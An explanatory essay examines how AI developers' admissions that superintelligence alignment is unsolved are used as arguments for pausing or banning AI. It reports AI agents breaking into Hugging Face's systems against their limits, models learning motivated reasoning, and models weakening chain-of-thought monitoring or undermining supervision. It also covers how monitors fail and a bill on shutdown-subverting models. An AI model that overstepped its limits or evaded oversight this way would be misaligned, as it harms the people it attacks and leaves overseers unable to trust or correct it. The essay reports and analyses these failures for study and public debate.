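# AI developers' admissions that superintelligence alignment is unsolved, as evidence for a halt

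## The argument and its terms

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that they do not know how to control the far more capable systems they are working towards. People who want that work stopped quote these statements and argue that if even the builders admit this, governments should not let them continue. Most of the executives who give these warnings ask only for slower development or regulation.

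On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing a model named GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work.) Moments earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), the company had admitted that it was less and less able to control or even monitor its systems. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Sanders gave AI companies' own words as a reason, saying in his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that their leaders "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology".

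A company's admission that superintelligence alignment is unsolved is hard to interpret. If the company believes what it says, it has an obvious reason to stop. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason to say it, unless the warning brings some commercial or political benefit, as some critics suspect.

### What "unsolved" means

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations unlike its training. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the task in front of it, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions conflict or the setting is unfamiliar or hostile. He regards generalisation as the fundamental challenge, because a model learns from a limited set of situations and then works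 in others, where its developers cannot be sure how it will act. His example is the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents obeyed a limit against manipulating people into giving them access, but ignored other limits that were consistent with the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

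Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in most domains, but people use the word loosely, and Gizmodo calls it a nebulous term with no clear-cut definition. This matters once the word enters a law. In their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar apply it to systems whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a "broad range" of areas, and also to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A machine that merely equalled people across a broad range of tasks would fall under their ban, though few researchers would call it superintelligent. The press release has "surpass human intelligence" instead, which is a higher bar. Depending on how a regulator read "broad range", the summary's wording might reach systems not far from the ones that frontier developers already sell. (A frontier developer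 is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.)

The case for calling alignment unsolved starts from how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the model writes a proof, or a plan for a computer network, that no rater can follow, the ratings reflect what looks good to the raters, and the model can be rated highly for being convincing when it is wrong. Adding more raters of the same ability does not help. OpenAI gave this reason in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) when it announced that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team that OpenAI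 set up for the problem, describes the same limit in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He writes that the method has been very successful on "AI systems dumber than us" and that nobody yet knows what will happen beyond that.

"Unsolved" means that nobody has a method known to work on systems smarter than the people overseeing them. Today's models can behave well while the problem remains unsolved. Pachocki, for example, considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and still thinks the problem is open. The definition says "known" because OpenAI, in its 2023 text, counted evidence that convinces other researchers as part of the solution. A method that happened to work, but that nobody could verify, would therefore leave the problem unsolved.

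Verification depends on monitorability, meaning how well developers can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything out. This is a worrying admission from a chief scientist, but it is narrower than the claim in the press account of the Astra launch, which describes an inability "to control or even monitor" AI systems.

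Some specialists think the good behaviour of current models should count for more. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expects existing strategies to be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. The article nonetheless concludes that alignment remains unsolved. The disagreement is about how far success with current systems carries over to much smarter ones, which do not yet exist and so cannot be tested.

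### Four proposals that go by one name

Calls to "stop AI" cover at least four proposals, which differ in what would stop and in what would let it start again.

A temporary pause has a planned end. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. A bill against new AI data centers (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes the letter in its findings. Sanders and Casar also want a pause on advanced AI, but theirs would last until a new federal regulator is operating, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. With a slow Congress, that could take much longer than six months.

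The reasoning behind an indefinite shutdown, one with no set end date, appears in *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Someone who believes that will not think a six-month pause makes much difference. It also matters who takes part, because the fear that a rival will pull ahead is a much weaker objection to a pause that binds every company and country than to one that a single company or country observes alone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejects a pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asks him to say whether he would still reject an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

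A ban on superintelligence forbids systems above a stated capability and may leave the rest of AI legal. In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, called for a prohibition lasting until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, and strong public support. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to ask for an outright ban, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill was unveiled on 23 September. Such a ban could restrain more than its wording suggests, since a developer cannot always tell before a training run whether the resulting model will exceed the stated capability.

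Most developers ask for a slowdown, in which development continues at a reduced speed or through checkpoints. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later he proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors. The wait is meant to restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

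The four proposals overlap. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei also wants the government to have the power to halt development temporarily on safety grounds, so his slowdown could include a pause. On the same day, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which is closer to a cap on capability than to a slowdown. Sanders and Casar put a pause and a ban into one bill. But the proposals also compete. When Amodei published his plan, Casar answered that blog posts were nice, that laws were better, and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Pachocki and Amodei both asked for measures other than a ban, even if campaigners quote them in support of one.

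### The argument in steps

Few people who use the developers' warnings lay out the whole argument. Sanders gets from the acknowledgements to the conclusion in about two sentences. At full length it runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier developers say that alignment is unsolved and that their technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. They know more about the technology than anyone else, and they would gain by denying the danger.
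3. So alignment is unsolved, and the technology is dangerous.
4. Nobody should build what they cannot control.
5. So frontier AI development should halt.

The argument consists of two inferences. The first is that superintelligence alignment is unsolved, because AI developers say so and are in a position to know. The second is that development should stop because alignment is unsolved.

The inference from developers' admissions to the conclusion that alignment is unsolved relies on the idea of a statement against interest, which listeners tend to believe because it harms the person who makes it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* says the warnings come from the people with the clearest view of the technology "and the strongest incentives to keep the race going". Critics dispute both the knowledge and the incentives. The Washington Post's editorial board, quoted in The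 Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, denies that people who work on AI have "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". National Review's editors, in The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, distrust market leaders who ask for regulation, because rules can entrench the companies that helped to shape them, an outcome usually called regulatory capture.

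The Post's objection is a fair reply to a forecast of what superintelligence will do to humanity. It is much weaker against a developer's statement that it has no method for controlling a superintelligence, because that statement describes the current state of the company's own research, about which its staff do have special knowledge.

Amodei is the clearest example of someone who accepts the danger but opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He seems to accept some version of the rule that nobody should build what they cannot control, but he takes "cannot" to mean "could never", while Sanders and Casar take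 it to mean "cannot now". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, makes a different objection, that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This objection would stand even if the rule were beyond dispute.

The five steps also omit a premise. The developers say they cannot control a superintelligence, but a halt would stop work on the models they are training now. The argument therefore needs to add that the next few models will themselves be uncontrollable, or will lead to an uncontrollable system before anyone can intervene. The usual reason for thinking so is recursive self-improvement, and Pachocki strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into that stage. A ban on superintelligence alone does not need this premise, at least in principle.

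Either inference can fail while the other holds. If every warning were marketing, the statements would prove nothing, but alignment might still be unsolved and a halt might still be right. The evidence would then have to come from sources independent of the companies, such as outside investigations of incidents. Vice President JD Vance came close to endorsing the step from danger to halt without granting the danger. "If you're building Frankenstein," he said, "stop." Even if the warnings are sincere and accurate, a halt might be impossible to enforce or might hand the lead to a less careful developer. Evidence of danger therefore does not settle which of the four proposals would help.

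### Who speaks, and at what risk

How strongly a warning supports the claim that alignment is unsolved depends partly on its audience and on what the speaker stands to lose. A company risks little by publishing a blog post, since it picks the moment and the wording. Its readers include legislators, rivals and possible recruits, and OpenAI's 2023 announcement also advertised jobs. A technical post is better evidence in one respect, because researchers elsewhere can check it against their own results. Pachocki's post, for example, names the training methods OpenAI uses and explains how each one fails.

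An estimate given in an interview offers much less to check. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that inside a laboratory a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but the public hears it as it would hear the same figure from Boeing's head of safety before take-off.

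Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". Giving up a job is a costly signal, meaning an action that would not be worth taking for someone who did not believe the claim behind it. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him in public and kept his job. Weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public, Hubinger wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Some onlookers took the post for a blunder, and others for a calculated use of fear.

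US law requires a company that sells shares to disclose what could harm investors, in a prospectus that its directors and senior officers sign. Anthropic's filing of 26 October warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The signatures and the legal duty make this seem the most solemn admission of all, but companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate risks in a prospectus. Omitting a danger can expose a company to lawsuits, which encourages long lists of risks, and the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly produce them. A company selling shares also wants to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz's close reading of the document, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. Hubinger said that Anthropic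 lacks a plan today, whereas the prospectus, as summarised in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, warns that models "may" develop too quickly for the company to evaluate, safeguard or align them adequately.

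## How campaigners and legislators cite the developers

Campaigners were citing OpenAI's alignment plans even before its 2023 announcement. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. One of his reasons was that OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work. He added that DeepMind had no plan at all. A company that expects a later AI to solve alignment has not solved it yet, and will have to rely on that AI before anyone knows how to make it reliable. A defender of the plan can reply that the AI need not be superintelligent and that people can check its work. That may be true, but the plan is still a way of looking for a solution, so Yudkowsky was right that OpenAI did not have one.

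### The campaign documents

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide pause, makes both of Yudkowsky's points in a leaflet that, judging by its references, dates from late 2023 or soon after. It calls control of AI "currently an unsolved research problem", citing a research paper rather than a developer. It then says that OpenAI's "official plan to prevent human extinction" is to have future AI systems solve alignment, and that DeepMind "has not published any strategy". From this, PauseAI concludes that no one has a serious plan and that governments should enforce a pause.

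The words about preventing extinction are PauseAI's own. The OpenAI post in the footnote is about the company's approach to alignment research, but a reader who sees "official plan" next to "human extinction" will probably assume that OpenAI used both phrases. PauseAI also writes much less in the leaflet about whether a pause could work. It answers the objection that China would never agree with "Maybe" and a shrug emoticon, then says people should try anyway. It lists human genetic modification, CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and geo-engineering as technologies that humanity has banned or slowed down.

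ControlAI, another campaign group, wants a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform any human, company or nation at any task. This threshold is far higher than the one Sanders and Casar set. ControlAI's campaign page, *Extinction from AI*, quotes Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Amodei saying he could see no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. But the argument for the ban depends on a different claim, that "nobody can currently control a superintelligence", and ControlAI quotes no developer in support of it. Altman and Amodei were talking about how bad the outcome could be. Someone can believe that a technology could cause a disaster and still believe that engineers know how to control it, as many people do about nuclear reactors. OpenAI's 2023 announcement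 would have been a better source, because in it the company said it had no solution to the control problem.

ControlAI also writes that the companies believe the benefits of superintelligence "are worth risking human extinction". None of the executives it quotes says this explicitly, and Amodei, as the previous section described, says he thinks AI can be built safely. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, only on hiring and spending.

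ControlAI is more careful in *AI Industry Leaders*, a much longer list that gives a date and source for each quotation. It keeps Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's optimism alongside his remark that the underlying risk is "pretty high". It also includes statements that bear more directly on control. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in May 2024 that the field's understanding was still rudimentary in many ways. A month earlier, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that until people could prove it safe, "we shouldn't be inventing it". This is close to saying that nobody should build what they cannot control, a rule few executives state so plainly. But ControlAI added the word "safe" in brackets, so how much Suleyman conceded depends on what he had just been discussing.

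Developers sometimes quote the campaigners. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and ControlAI lists an endorsement of the book from Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for only a few days in 2023. Because his tenure was so short, his praise is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers think.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, took another approach in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a prohibition that Hinton and Bengio supported. The statement's central demand does not depend on any developer's admission. The prohibition could not be lifted without broad scientific consensus on safety, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence. Developers' admissions are unusually strong evidence under this standard, because a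 few senior researchers saying that the problem is open is enough to show that no such consensus exists, even if they turn out to be wrong.

### The developers' words in Congress

Sanders put executives' warnings into a bill in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards. Its opening findings, which explain why Congress should act, list ten entries under the heading of catastrophic consequences. Most are about jobs, such as a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of US white-collar work. Only the entry on Hinton gives a probability of extinction, and none of the ten mentions that alignment is unsolved.

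The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, is much more directly about control. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors' definition covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This is narrower than the definition in their 3 September summary, which said "match or exceed" and also covered any system that could easily be modified to reach that level.

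Even the narrower wording is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI (outperforming people at most valuable work). When Brockman welcomed everyone to "the AGI era", he may have given a future regulator some evidence that OpenAI was approaching the prohibited level. If the bill became law, executives would have a reason to be careful about claiming progress, as well as about warning of danger.

The bill's pause could not end until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running. According to Barrett, companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release each model, and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. The sponsors say in a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate that the department would monitor models throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as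 the ability to subvert a shutdown command. The bill's penalties include prison terms for individuals and, for companies, the loss of their charters and the surrender of their technology to the government for destruction. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Casar told reporters that nobody was coming to take away their ChatGPT, but that Congress could not let a few billionaires develop "a technology that they admit puts countless lives at risk". That reassurance is hard to reconcile with another part of the bill, which by his account would prohibit models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people. The sponsors had said three weeks earlier that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged AI escaping their control, so the prohibition might cover models already in use, depending on how the department applied it.

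Casar had put the admission differently in a 14 September post, which appears in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). He wrote that billionaires were racing to build technology "they admit they can't control". Many executives have said that AI puts lives at risk, but fewer have said that they cannot control what they are building, and those who have were mostly talking about future systems.

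The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it had poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027.

Sanders made the case again on the Senate floor on 2 December, calling AI a national emergency. He said he was no expert but listened to experts. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* names four of them. Hinton thinks humanity could be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within a few decades. Bengio said "we still don't know how to make sure" that the machines will not turn against us. Sanders also cited Amodei's January 2026 statement that AI systems are "unpredictable and difficult to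 control". Elon Musk, who heads xAI, thinks humans are unlikely to still control AI in ten years. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* adds a fifth, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who said that he and others earnestly believe AI could kill all humans.

Three of the five work for developers, but the plainest statement that superintelligence alignment is unsolved came from Bengio, an academic. PauseAI relied on a research paper for that point, and ControlAI quoted nobody. Advocates mostly quote the companies on how dangerous AI is, although some of the companies' best evidence is about what they do not know how to do.

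### Three uses of the same words

Advocates use these quotations to prove that alignment is unsolved, to show that fear of AI is not a fringe view, and to accuse the companies of hypocrisy. A quotation that works for one purpose can be useless for another.

To prove that alignment is unsolved, an advocate needs a recent statement about methods from someone who knows the research, because a breakthrough could have made an older one obsolete. Pachocki's post and Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet both qualify. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe is not enough, because a person might base it on worries about terrorists or careless governments. Each company can speak with authority only about its own work, so to prove that nobody has a solution, an advocate also needs similar statements from the other developers, or a reason to think that word of a solution would have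 got out.

To show that a view is not fringe, campaigners need speakers who are senior, sincere and reasonably numerous, but the speakers do not have to be right. The best source is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and signed by Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They agreed that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI turns this into a warning of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". That is a stronger claim, because two problems can both deserve priority without being equally likely or equally deadly. Citing only worried people also cannot show how common the worry is. That requires a survey, or at least some mention of dissenters, such as PauseAI's mention of Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers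 who disagree.

Berkemeyer reports in *Bernie Sanders Demands Companies ‘Pause AI Development’ ‘In The Interest Of Humanity’* that Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg in August 2026 to demand an immediate pause. According to Common Dreams, he called their course "a betrayal of your own stated commitments" and told them to stand by their word. His Senate office listed those commitments when it announced the bill in September. Meta had promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outpaced their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its models got ahead of its safeguards.

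These are conditional promises, so Sanders has to show that the conditions were met. His strongest evidence is the Hugging Face attack and his office's statement that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. He also argued in the letter that AI had reached a critical threshold, and cited the head of the CIA, who had compared AI models to digital nuclear weapons. But this charge depends on the thresholds in each company's own policy, and the CIA director's opinion is not evidence of whether a company crossed them. Sanders and Casar also do not say whether Anthropic's 2023 commitment was still part of its policy three years later.

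The companies dispute the charge too. On the day the bill appeared, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own in the past and would do so again. By the December speech, Amodei had announced a delay in training Anthropic's most advanced models. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes this as halting their development, which overstates a temporary delay.

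Proving that the companies are hypocritical can also weaken the case of anyone who relies on them as witnesses, because executives who don't act as though they believe their warnings may not believe them. In a December speech, Sanders asked senators to take Musk's and Amodei's warnings seriously, but he also mocked the idea of trusting the billionaires who own AI companies, including Musk, to be honest. He could reply that people should believe a company when it admits a danger and doubt it when it offers reassurance. This is a sensible rule if the admission goes against the company's interests.

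Sanders also had a fallback argument that relies less on the witnesses. He said his critics might be right, but he would "rather be safe than sorry". For this argument the warnings only have to be plausible, but it also has to account for the downsides of a halt. His comparisons with an unsafe toy and a restaurant that makes its customers sick do not do this. In both examples people have already been hurt, and closing one restaurant does not give China an advantage, as halting AI development might.

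### Checking the quotations

PauseAI's claim that DeepMind has no published safety strategy is out of date, because DeepMind published a long paper on its approach to technical AGI safety in April 2025. The paper does not answer the larger criticism that alignment is unsolved, since it describes a strategy rather than a solution. But PauseAI can no longer cite the lack of a document as evidence that DeepMind has no serious plan, and would have to explain what is wrong with the plan.

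Altman's sentence about the greatest threat to humanity is from February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI. ControlAI's campaign page gives no date for it and prints it under his present title. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list of references for an online video, dates it to 2023, apparently because a newspaper repeated it in a profile that year. The sentence is therefore not evidence of what OpenAI had learned from building advanced AI, though it is still evidence of Altman's opinion. ControlAI's dated list records that he answered "Yes" in October 2025 when asked whether he still thought so, and advocates would do better to cite that answer.

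Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has been quoted less accurately. The video's references include a social media post that says Legg gives a 50% chance of AGI within three years and then a 5–50% chance of extinction one year later. The AGI forecast is from January 2025, but the extinction figures are from June 2011, when Legg was asked about a technology that barely existed and answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The post combines the two remarks and omits "I don't know," which was arguably the most informative part of his answer. Another post in the same list does mention 2011 and puts the extinction estimate in the past tense.

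A nearly word-for-word quotation can still confuse readers if it omits context, as with Hinton's estimates of existential risk. The video's source list has him saying in 2024 that he thinks the risk is more than 50%, while Sanders gives his estimate as 10–20%. A reader who saw both figures might suspect that one was invented or that Hinton had changed his mind. The difference is explained in the longer quotation in ControlAI's dated list, where Hinton adds that he does not usually give the higher figure because other people think the risk is lower.

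In the December speech, Sanders said that Bengio had "recently" made his remark about machines turning against us. ControlAI dates a nearly identical sentence to April 2025, about 20 months earlier. The age of the remark probably does not matter much, because Bengio has warned about AI so often since then. But in ControlAI's version, Bengio was talking about the smarter-than-human machines that companies aim to build, while Sanders's version has only "the machines", which a listener could take to mean today's chatbots. This omission matters because a ban on superintelligence and a pause on current development are separate parts of Sanders's bill.

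A remark by Amodei raises the same problem. In the findings of the data-center bill, Sanders lists him among the leaders who have called for regulation and "reasonable pauses", and quotes him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries did the same. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* dates the remark to February 2026. To his credit, Sanders kept the condition about other countries. But Amodei was talking about a slowdown, and by the end of the year he had publicly rejected a pause. Hassabis fits the description better. He said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too.

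## What the companies have published about unsolved alignment

The best-known admission comes from OpenAI's announcement of July 2023: "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". A footnote explains that the company chose the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. OpenAI aimed at this harder target because it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop. Superintelligence seemed far off, but the company thought it could arrive within the decade. Its work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT was separate.

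OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes making a superintelligence safe as "an open research question", but says that the risks of the systems of the time "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies". OpenAI wanted companies to be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Anyone who quotes the 2023 admission as a reason to stop ordinary model training is therefore using it to support a conclusion that OpenAI rejected at the time. Still, OpenAI also suggested a slowdown in the same post, three years before the warnings of 2026. The leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, and an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, could oversee the largest projects.

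### The plan and the optimism

The main reason OpenAI gave in 2023 for having no solution was that people cannot reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are, and so cannot train it by feedback. A less noticed footnote adds that two other assumptions might fail, since models might stop generalising well once in use and might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. By 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was writing about versions of both as practical problems.

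The proposed solution was to build an AI that does alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Its developers would train it partly by using other AI systems to point out flaws a human judge might miss. They would also study how far that oversight carried over to tasks nobody could check. They would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them.

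Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, explained the reasoning in an interview soon afterwards. He said that people alive today may never be able to align a superintelligence directly, but they only have to align the next generation of models, which is a much easier problem, and that generation can then help align the one after it. The plan depends on every step working, because a generation with an unnoticed flaw would help check its successor. Tests on deliberately misaligned models can only show whether the methods catch the kinds of misalignment that researchers thought to plant.

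OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve superintelligence alignment, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by the date of the announcement. It said it was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem", and called superintelligence alignment a tractable machine learning problem. It gave three reasons: many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, ways of measuring progress were improving, and researchers could study much of the problem on existing models.

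Quotations of the admission usually omit the company's optimism about finding a solution. The omission does not make the admission false, since a company can lack a solution and expect to find one, but it matters when arguing from the danger to a halt. A reader who thinks the problem will take four years of hard work may want a temporary pause or none at all, while one who thinks it hopeless would want a permanent ban. The optimism also deserves some skepticism, because it comes from a post written to recruit researchers, and calling the problem hopeless would have discouraged them from applying.

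In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. In the optimistic scenarios it described, existing techniques are already largely enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, controlling a system more capable than humans is essentially impossible, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic's job in that case would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

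Anthropic added that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. If that is right, the good behaviour of current models does little to show which scenario we are in, yet people who now expect existing methods to be enough rely on it. The caveat is awkward for campaigners too, because it makes the pessimistic view hard to confirm or refute before someone builds the dangerous system.

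Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, reads more like an engineering plan. It assumes that AI progress will not stop at human level, so DeepMind, like OpenAI, must find a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The paper also proposes having AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems. It adds a second line of defence, monitoring and access controls, which should limit the harm if training still produces a misaligned model. DeepMind would hardly need that second line if it had a training method it could trust, so the paper implicitly admits that it lacks one, though much less directly than OpenAI does.

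### From future systems to current ones

In a November 2025 post quoted in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025), OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligence before they could reliably align and control it, and that this would take more technical work. OpenAI also asked whether the world should slow development to study systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

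OpenAI's rule covers only what companies "deploy", so a company could obey it and still train a superintelligence, or use one internally, before it knew how to control it. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described trouble during internal use of a much less capable system, a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. It then turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. This admission is based on failures that staff observed in a real system. It shows that the tests had gaps, but not that the gaps are permanent, since OpenAI noticed the problem and worked on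 it.

### Why Pachocki thinks the methods fall short

*An Alien Mind*, from September 2026, is the fullest explanation any of these companies' leaders has given of what is missing, and much of it is about models already in use. Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". A developer repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and gets a system that nobody can fully describe. Large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he doubts it will get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

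Without such a theory, developers have to train a model and see whether its values hold. He describes two families of training methods, which can fail in different ways.

One is reinforcement learning against written principles. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a specification or "constitution" and rewards the model for following it. Pachocki thinks this can be very effective in the average case. But it is brittle, because the grader can only reward good behaviour in situations that come up in training. He sees the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents respected one limit and ignored others, as a failure of this kind.

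The other family uses what the model has already learned from human writing. Developers write training texts meant to bring out good behaviour, or steer the model towards a well-behaved character it can already imitate. But when they later train the same model hard on very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, where its thoughts still sound principled but it bends them to reach the goal. Pachocki believes something like this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

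OpenAI combines the methods, which helps, but their weaknesses do not obviously cancel out. Training on very difficult objectives is a large part of what makes recent models useful, so a developer cannot simply leave it out to protect the model's character. Part of OpenAI's 2023 proposal is now routine, with AI systems doing much of the grading that the company once worried people would be unable to do. Pachocki complains that even a good grader sees only a sample of the situations the model will meet.

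Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. An agent that works persistently at its assigned task shows good goal alignment, which companies can sell. When Pachocki talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment, which includes holding to human values whether or not the model believes anyone is watching. Commercial success with obedient assistants is therefore weak evidence that work on value alignment, the harder problem, is going well.

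### The failing monitor

Since nobody can prove that a training method works, Pachocki considers the ability to check the result arguably even more important than the method. OpenAI checks mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. If the company rewards only the outcome and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid later pressure to train the reasoning to look nice.

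This check has become less reliable as models have learned to do more without written reasoning. Pachocki gives two further reasons: newer models are better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and they mix their thinking with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary it was trying to protect between supervised and unsupervised text.

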